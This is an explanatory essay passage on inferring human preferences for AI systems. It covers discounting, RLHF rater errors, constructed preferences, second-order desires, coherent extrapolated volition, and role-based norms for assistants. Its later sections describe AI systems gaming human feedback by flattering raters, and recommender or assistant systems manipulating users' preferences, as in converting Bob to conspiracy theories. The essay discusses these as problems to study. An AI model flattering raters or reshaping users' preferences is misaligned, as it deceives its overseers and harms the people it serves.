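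Skalse and Abate describe this ambiguity exactly for naive and sophisticated people who choose by the Boltzmann formula. Let Q(s, a) be the value of action a in situation s, as the person sees it at the time. Two rewards produce the same behaviour if and only if

Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s),

where Φ(s) can be any number that depends only on the situation. In other words, the value of every option in a situation can rise or fall by the same amount without affecting what she does.

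The behaviour of someone who discounts exponentially leaves the same kind of ambiguity, but it can be harmless. If the machine plans for her using her own discount rate, every reward that fits her behaviour leads to the same actions. The ambiguity causes trouble when the machine uses a different discount function, as it might if its designers didn't want it to copy a hyperbolic discounter's changes of mind.

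Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is almost universal in tasks that are certain to end. If the machine discounts exponentially and its discount for the first step of delay differs from the person's, then for any true reward, another reward fits the person's behaviour equally well but has a different best plan. If the two discounts agree on the first step but not on all later ones, the problem still arises in some tasks.

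This ambiguity matters if a machine has to advise her, but not if it only has to predict what she will do in that task, because every reward that fits gives the same predictions there. But the theorems concern behaviour in a single known task, and a different task can provide the missing information. Suppose both women could make a binding booking to exercise at the next step. The first would value it at −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 and accept, while the second would value it at −1/2 and refuse. A similar experiment wouldn't help with the man and his umbrella, because the two explanations predict the same behaviour in every task.

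In practice, the machine would also have to learn how she discounts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) developed a way to estimate a discount function from a series of decisions, but tested it only on two simulated problems.

### When raters miss the difference

Companies already infer people's preferences on a large scale when they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that predicts which answer the raters will choose. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is the Boltzmann formula with two options. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that this model may be wrong because people's preferences are often inconsistent.

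Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, examines one way it can be wrong. If raters split evenly between two answers, the formula implies that the answers are about equally good. But one may contain a serious error that most raters miss. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing one answer over another are

η + βΔ,

where Δ is the true difference in quality, β measures how well raters notice it, and η is a default tendency, such as a habit of choosing the answer that comes first. Unlike in the usual formula, β can be different for every pair.

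Suppose answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60%, and B over C 88%, perhaps because C's flaw is obvious next to B but hard to notice next to A. The majority is right about every pair. But if raters see each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their overall share of wins. That share is 60% for A and 64% for B, so the model puts B first, and hiring more raters wouldn't change this.

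A more flexible reward model wouldn't solve the problem either. Xing proves that any set of rewards fits the comparisons if the default tendencies can take any value. Armstrong and Mindermann have a similar result for planners.

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in people's votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare language models. Xing dropped ties and rarely compared pairs, which left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Cycles that no single set of scores could represent made up 4.2% of the pattern in the votes, compared with an average of 2.5% expected from chance. The difference was statistically significant but small, and it weakened when ties counted as half a win for each model. Uneven attention may not be the cause, because the votes come from many people and pooling consistent rankings can also produce cycles.

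Researchers have tried to deal with such errors by changing either the training method or the raters' answers. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* adds a second model that predicts people's comparisons without assuming that they come from a reward, and uses it to make training more reliable when the first model is wrong. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tries to make raters' comparisons fit the model better, for example by training the raters or asking them a different question. This helps only if the model also reflects what the raters want.

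### What other evidence could help?

A machine could learn people's biases from data instead of relying on a programmer to list them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) examines this approach. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a promising method that starts with a planner whose only mistakes are random and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational agent. Another is to train the machine on tasks where it already knows the person's reward, so that any difference between her behavior and the best behavior for that reward must come from her planning. Both methods need a normative assumption. The first assumes people are nearly rational, and the second requires someone to say what the person wanted in the training tasks.

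Biases can even make a goal easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger, so her route doesn't show which she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. A machine could infer her preference from her route if it knew she was an optimist.

Difficult decisions can also be more informative than easy ones. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who make yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty and must weigh one kind of mistake against another. Suppose a doctor treats patients whenever the chance of an infection is above 20%. She is indifferent at 20%, so to her a missed infection is four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If every patient were obviously ill or obviously well, a learner couldn't infer this ratio from her decisions.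 The paper shows that, with enough uncertainty, a learner can identify the ratio exactly even if the person doesn't decide optimally.

How long someone takes to choose is another clue. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 comparisons between tilted bars, choosing the one closer to a target angle. They took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The response time for a single choice revealed a little about the size of the difference, which was more than the choice itself revealed. But people could see the differences between the bars, whereas someone who overlooks an error in a long answer might choose quickly because she thinks there is nothing to find. Response times may therefore not reveal the errors that matter most.

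Machines can combine several kinds of evidence about what a person wants. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies the Boltzmann formula to demonstrations, comparisons and decisions about whether to switch a robot off. Each kind rules out some rewards, and the machine can keep those that fit all the evidence. However, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) explains that feedback is misspecified if the machine makes the wrong assumption about how it arose. A wrong assumption about one kind of evidence may lead the machine to discard the true reward.

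The most obvious extra evidence is what people say. The woman who passes the bakery could tell the machine that she wants to stop eating pastries. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of, on the assumption that their preferences are the same in both cases and only the biases differ. For example, people seem to discount the future more steeply in their actions than in their stated preferences. The comparison can reveal a bias only if the bias affects actions and approval to different degrees.

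But speech is also behaviour, so a machine could treat everything people say as something they do for effect, like a dishonest politician's speech, and explain it in the same useless ways as before. Armstrong hopes that a few labelled examples of preferences, beliefs and biases would be enough to prevent this. Once the machine could roughly identify preferences, it could learn much more from novels, psychology papers and ordinary conversation.

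He also describes a pessimistic possibility, in which the three categories are so entangled in the brain that a few examples can't separate them. For instance, being influenced by an irrelevant number may be closer to a taste for chocolate than to other biases such as hindsight. The machine would then classify the labelled cases correctly but make serious mistakes on others, however intelligent it was.

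Whoever writes the labels also strongly influences the result. If they count Alice's stop at the donut shop as a mistake, the machine will learn to help her walk past the shop. If they count it as a preference, the machine may suggest the nearer branch.

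## If a person's preferences conflict, which of them is the person's goal?

Alice, the walker in the last section, meant to eat at the vegetarian cafe when she set out, but at the door of the donut shop she wanted a donut more. A machine that could read her preferences perfectly would still have to decide whether to remind her of the cafe or help her order a donut. More facts about Alice may not settle this, because both preferences are hers.

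### Do people have a preference before anyone asks?

If people have stable preferences and merely make mistakes when acting on them, a machine only has to correct for the mistakes to identify their goals. But Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, argues that when options are complex or unfamiliar, as with jobs, homes or surgical treatments, people have no existing ranking of them and construct one when asked.

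In an experiment he uses as an example, people compared two road safety programmes, one of which would save more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% took that programme, which cost $55 million. Other participants saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the amount that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Someone who writes $40 million for the programme that saves more lives would presumably reject it at $55 million. Only 4% of people favoured it by this measure.

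Slovic argues that people look for a reason when they choose, and saving more lives is an easy reason to defend. To fill in a figure, they have to decide how much money to trade for each life, so they give cost more weight. In a similar experiment, 41% of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer. A pan balance and a kitchen scale put two parcels in the same order because each parcel has a weight before anyone weighs it. Slovic thinks many preferences don't exist until people are asked about them, so choosing and pricing can put the same options in different orders.

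Preferences that people construct for one decision may not last. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences changed as they made a decision, then returned to their starting point, within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. They concluded that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand. But the result also fits the rival view that people have stable underlying preferences, since they had a starting point to return to.

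Loomes and Pogrebna's experiments with repeated choices also provide evidence for stable preferences. Slovic reports that some experimenters eliminated preference reversals in markets with harsh penalties for inconsistency. But the people in these markets may have built a consistent set of preferences because of the penalties, rather than discovered what they had wanted all along.

Both views are probably right about different choices. Someone who has drunk tea every morning for thirty years doesn't invent a preference when a waiter asks, but a patient choosing between two operations may well invent one, and the doctor's description of the options helps to produce her answer. Slovic cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who concluded that doctors can't avoid influencing the patient by leaving the decision to her, and should use their influence consciously without dominating her. A machine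 that asks people what they want would be in the same position.

### Two rewards that fade at different speeds

Even a person with perfectly definite preferences can leave a machine without a single goal to pursue. Armstrong's forum post *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model* describes someone with two sources of reward, one long-term (R_l) and one short-term (R_s). At time t, he values his future at

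R(t) = Σ [γ_l^τ × R_l(t + τ) + γ_s^τ × R_s(t + τ)],

where the sum runs over every delay τ from zero upwards. The discount factor γ_s is smaller than γ_l, so short-term rewards lose value faster with delay. Each day he starts the sum again from that day, which makes him inconsistent.

Suppose an evening at the piano gives a man 10 units of long-term reward, discounted by γ_l = 0.99 per day, and an evening of television gives him 15 units of short-term reward, discounted by γ_s = 0.9 per day. He prefers television for tonight, by 15 to 10, but the piano for an evening ten days away, by 9.0 to 5.2. His preference switches to television when the evening is between five and four days away. If he books a practice room a week ahead for two evenings and decides about the other five on the night, he will play twice a week and watch television the rest of the time.

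A machine that wants to give him one consistent goal could use any of these rules:

| Rule | What he does |
|---|---|
| Freeze today's weights | Television for five evenings, then the piano every evening |
| Discount both rewards at the same rate | Television every evening |
| Count only the long-term reward | The piano every evening |
| Count only the short-term reward | Television every evening, even if the alternative is a concert worth 20 units |
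| Reproduce his usual week | The piano on two evenings, television on five |

Freezing the weights favours the long-term reward, even though it looks neutral. The ratio of the frozen weight on television to the weight on the piano is multiplied by γ_s/γ_l each day. After thirty days that ratio is about 6% of what it was, so a programme would have to be worth more than 170 units to keep him from the piano.

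Making the two rates equal has the opposite effect, because the short-term reward now counts fully in long-term plans. It also doesn't settle which rate to use. With a common factor of 0.99, he would give up tonight's television for a reward of 21 units in thirty days, but with a factor of 0.9 he would want more than 350 units.

Armstrong's last suggestion is to design a reward that reproduces the way the man typically lives, perhaps more efficiently. For example, the machine could move his piano evenings to the nights with the worst television. This suits a man who considers his television habit a quirk, but one who considers it a vice may want the machine to remove it.

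Each of these rules gives the man preferences that no longer change as the evening approaches. Consistency therefore requires him to change something, but it doesn't determine what.

In a comment on *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, a reader argued that freezing the weights is correct by definition, since an agent that designs its successor today will want the successor to share today's values. But the man could make the same argument on any day. If he freezes his weights this Monday, he will play the piano next Monday, whereas waiting until next Monday to freeze them gives him another five evenings of television first. We can infer from the argument what he would choose today, but not why that choice should bind him next week.

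### Siding with the long-run planner

Most people would probably tell the machine to side with the planner who books the practice room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* gives a reason: a person often has large-scale, ongoing concerns that she remains answerable to, and a series of decisions can serve those concerns very badly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on preferences describes an extreme case, the philosopher Warren Quinn's self-torturer. A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one, for $10,000, but he may never turn it down. He can barely notice the extra pain of a single step, so each week he prefers to take the money. By the end he is in such agony that he would give back his whole fortune to return to 0. His concern for his life as a whole deserves more weight than his weekly preferences, but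 it doesn't determine where he should stop, because at any setting he would still prefer one more step.

Long-term plans can also be bad for the person who makes them. The forum post *Akrasia, hyperbolic discounting, and picoeconomics*, a review of Ainslie's work, notes that willpower has dangers, and that the bargains people make with their future selves can lead them to act against both their short-term and long-term interests. For example, a man who resolves never to leave work before eight may keep to this for years and lose his evenings and eventually his marriage.

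The planner isn't impartial either. When the runner from the first section decides on Sunday evening to get up at six, it is easy for her to be strict because she doesn't yet feel how tired she will be in the morning. As the encyclopedia acknowledges, some people also change so much that no large-scale concern lasts throughout their lives, so there is no long-run planner to side with.

### What would she want if she knew more?

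Another proposal is to ask what the person would want if they were better informed. The philosopher Peter Railton gave a well-known version in 1986. In his example, a traveller who is ill and dehydrated craves milk, which would make him worse. If he understood his condition, he would want his actual self to want clear fluids. On Railton's view, a person's good is what an ideally informed and clear-thinking version of them would want them to want in their actual position.

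In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something similar, called coherent extrapolated volition, as a goal for a very powerful AI system. The system would work out what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed.

Extrapolating a person's preferences works well for mistakes about facts. The traveller wants to recover, and milk is the wrong means. It works less well when two informed versions of a person would disagree. Someone who reads a monk's memoirs and then a politician's may end up admiring solitude, while the opposite order might have led her into politics. If neither order is the right one, her extrapolated preferences are no more definite than her present ones.

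There may also be no position from which a person could compare the lives open to her. Philosophers including David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised this objection in the 1990s. Suppose a young woman is choosing between life in a secluded convent and life in a city. A fully informed adviser would have to know what it is like to live each life. But part of what the convent is like is never having known the city, and an adviser who knows the city can't experience that.

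In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) accept informed preferences as a partial solution for people who are still learning about the world or themselves, but add that this doesn't cover a genuine change of values. A woman who takes up painting and comes to care more about it than about her career may be no better informed than before, so we can't choose between her old values and her new ones by asking which are better informed.

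### Counting only the choices that never conflict

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious rule in 2009. It ranks A above B only if the person never chooses B when A is available, however the options are presented. If her choices conflict, it ranks neither option above the other.

This rule can't produce a cycle. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above C and C above A. If someone offered her all three, she couldn't choose B, because A is available. She couldn't choose C, because B is available, or A, because C is. But she has to choose something, so at least one of the three rankings must be wrong.

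The guest in the first section chose tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea. If she takes tea when offered all three, the rule ranks tea above coffee and coffee above juice. It doesn't rank tea against juice, because she has picked each when the other was available.

The rule is little help in the cases where a person most needs it. It doesn't rank fruit against junk food for the Amsterdam office workers who planned to eat fruit and then took junk food. The same is true of the man with the piano and the television.

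Bernheim and Rangel allow an observer to discard choices that rest on a misunderstanding. If an American tourist in London looks the wrong way and steps in front of a bus, the observer can ignore that choice when working out what the tourist prefers. Discarding more choices makes the ranking more complete. Fruit ranks above chocolate if we discard the choices the office workers made on the spot, and below it if we discard the ones they made in advance. But we then need a reason to call one set of choices a mistake, which is the judgement the rule was supposed to avoid.

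### Preferences about preferences

The person herself might have a view about which preference she should act on. A woman who passes a bakery might want a pastry but wish she didn't. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made such second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, central to his account of the self. One of his examples is an addict who wants the drug but also wants not to want it. If he takes it, he acts on a desire he would rather not have. A willing addict, who is glad of his craving, has no such conflict.

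Following people's second-order desires respects them better than always favouring the long term, because someone who likes being spontaneous can tell the machine to leave her impulses alone. But in 1975 Gary Watson objected that second-order desires are just more desires, and that being about other desires gives them no special authority. A man whose parents taught him that rest is laziness may wish he never wanted to rest, and that wish may harm him more than his tiredness does.

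Second-order preferences can also conflict with one another. The woman might want to be someone who eats healthily and also someone who doesn't fuss about food. Asking which of these she would prefer to want raises the same problem, because her answers to that question can conflict too. If people construct their answers to questions about roads and computers, they probably also construct some of their answers to questions about themselves.

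### Is there a rational agent inside the person?

Economists often respond to evidence of inconsistency by treating departures from rational choice theory as mistakes and reconstructing the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticises this "purification" for assuming that each person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its actions.

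Suppose a customer takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. The position of the dishes seems irrelevant, so economists may say that it biases him. But we can't tell which dish he would take without this bias, because he hasn't made an error of logic or arithmetic that we could correct to get the answer. We can assume that he has an inner agent with a hidden preference for one of them, but his choices don't show that it exists.

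The criticism also applies to machines. Evans and colleagues' program, for example, relies on the assumption that subtracting Alice's biases would leave a consistent reward.

Hausman (2016) replies in *On the Econ within*, where he separates three objections: that purified preferences have no basis in psychology, that there is little evidence about what they are, and that policy should help people choose instead of satisfying their purified preferences. He questions all three. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answer in *‘On the Econ within’* that Hausman's response implicitly relies on an inner rational agent too. The philosopher Thoma (2020) calls their argument a powerful critique when assessing a later book by Sugden that develops it.

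*The Econ within or the Econ above* (2022) offers a more promising reply. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which is how well a person reasons, from structural rationality, which is how well her attitudes fit together. We can notice that a person's preferences don't fit together, and look for a set that does, without supposing that an inner rational agent already has it.

This removes the odd psychology, but the customer at the counter could still become consistent by always taking cake or by always taking fruit, and either would satisfy structural rationality. Purification is most convincing when the person would accept the correction as soon as they saw it, as the tourist would if someone shouted about the bus.

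### A machine that isn't sure

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what they are and learn about them from human behaviour. Russell defines a preference by imagining that a person could watch two films, each showing in detail a whole life she might lead, and then say which life she would rather have. That comparison covers both the pastry and the diet.

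Uncertainty makes the machine more careful. If it is unsure whether the woman at the bakery would want the pastry on reflection, it has a reason to ask her, to let her overrule it, and not to cancel her bank card whenever she goes near the shop. But uncertainty helps most if there is a right answer to learn. Someone who watched both films might still be unable to choose, or might choose differently depending on which she saw first. The machine could then keep asking questions indefinitely without getting closer to an answer.

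Russell also warned about machines that affect the preferences they are learning. A social media program built to get clicks can show people what they like, but it can also gradually change them into people whose clicks are easier to predict.

### Changing the preferences it serves

Carroll, Foote, Russell and colleagues (2024) studied this danger formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The usual mathematics assumes that a system maximises a fixed reward, but in their model the reward depends on the person's current state of mind, θ, which can change, partly because of what the system does. One action can therefore be good by the standards of one θ and bad by those of another.

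In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first Bob hates the idea, so showing him one lowers his satisfaction by 100 points. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one he sees after that raises his satisfaction by 100 points. A system that maximizes his total satisfaction, as he feels it at the time, will convert him, because from the third step on the total is higher than if it had left him alone.

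Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe two cases that we would judge differently. In Bob's case, it seems obvious that his original preferences should count, not his later ones. In the other case, a boy is afraid of water, hates his first swimming lesson and loves all the later ones, and most parents would book the lessons. The cases differ in whether the influence was legitimate, and the formal description doesn't contain that information.

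Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. None of them was satisfactory:

| Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards the system for changing them, as with Bob |
| Those she has at the end | Ignores her earlier objections completely |
| Those she has at the start | Can stop her from ever changing her mind |
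| Those she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her to improve them |
| Those she has at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | May allow the system to do almost nothing |
| Those she has now, looking one step ahead | Still rewards some influence and makes the system less capable |
| One set that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick it |
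| All those she could come to have, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

They place coherent extrapolated volition in the row for a single set of preferences picked as correct, along with Evans and colleagues' method of correcting for biases. The approach in the last row resembles Bernheim and Rangel's rule. It is safe because it requires agreement, but that requirement can also leave the system with nothing to do.

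A system that acts on a person's initial preferences can change them. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he doesn't pursue it. A system that serves this ambition will push him to become a poet, and he comes to dislike being one. The system will then keep encouraging him, because his life is going well by his original standards.

These problems arise in systems people already use. Carroll and colleagues argue that programs which learn to recommend videos or posts by maximising clicks over time implicitly use the preferences people have at each moment. Language models are usually trained on human ratings, which is closer to using the preferences people have at the end, since a rater judges an answer after reading it. This rewards the model for winning the rater over, for example by flattering her. Having a system plan less far ahead removes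 some kinds of influence, but it encourages clickbait, which attracts clicks immediately and loses the user's trust only later.

Carroll and colleagues don't conclude that the problem is hopeless. Even without a theory of how to do it, people manage to help friends whose preferences change, usually in ways everyone involved finds acceptable.

### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that researchers have been asking preferences to do too much. They reject four assumptions that they find throughout work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend:

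- People's behaviour is roughly an attempt to maximise the satisfaction of their preferences.
- A rational agent maximises expected utility.
- A system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
- A system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

Their main reason, which goes back to Slovic, is that a preference doesn't record why the person has it. They suggest that people evaluate options by several distinct values, then try to weigh those values against each other before deciding. Sometimes the weighing fails, for example when someone has to choose between poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country without political freedom. A machine that learned only the person's final choice would have very little basis for predicting what that person would want in a new situation.

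They still accept preferences as a guide in narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people will usually trade quality against cost and a machine can reasonably learn at what rate. The difficulty starts with a general assistant that helps someone over many years and in every part of her life.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose judging an AI assistant by a standard that comes from its role. By this standard, a good assistant doesn't claim to be certain what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options and leaves the decision to her. It gives weight to her values as well as her latest request, lets those values change without manipulating them, and refuses to harm other people for her. They argue that developers already partly apply this standard, because developers ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether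 the rater personally likes it.

Law offers a precedent in fiduciaries, such as trustees, lawyers and doctors, who have a duty to act with loyalty and care towards the people who rely on them (Benthall and Shekman, 2023, *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*). The duty exists because a client can't foresee every situation and write it into a contract. Courts have turned this duty into more specific rules. For example, a trustee must invest as a prudent investor would, but doesn't have to work out each beneficiary's exact attitude to risk.

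But a role doesn't remove the need for judgement about the person. In Benthall and Shekman's procedure, the designer has to assess the client's best interests before the system can be loyal to them, which raises the original question again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the standards for a role, but admit that they can't say exactly what the standards for a general assistant should be. If people construct their preferences when asked, they may also construct their judgements about good assistants, so the wording of the questions could influence the standards.

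Norms do have the advantage that people can agree on them without agreeing about what anyone really wants. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order her a burger. The assistant could follow a rule she accepted at the start, without deciding whether her goal is to avoid unhealthy food or to have the burger. For example, it could remind her once of what she said, wait ten minutes, and then order the burger if she still wants it.
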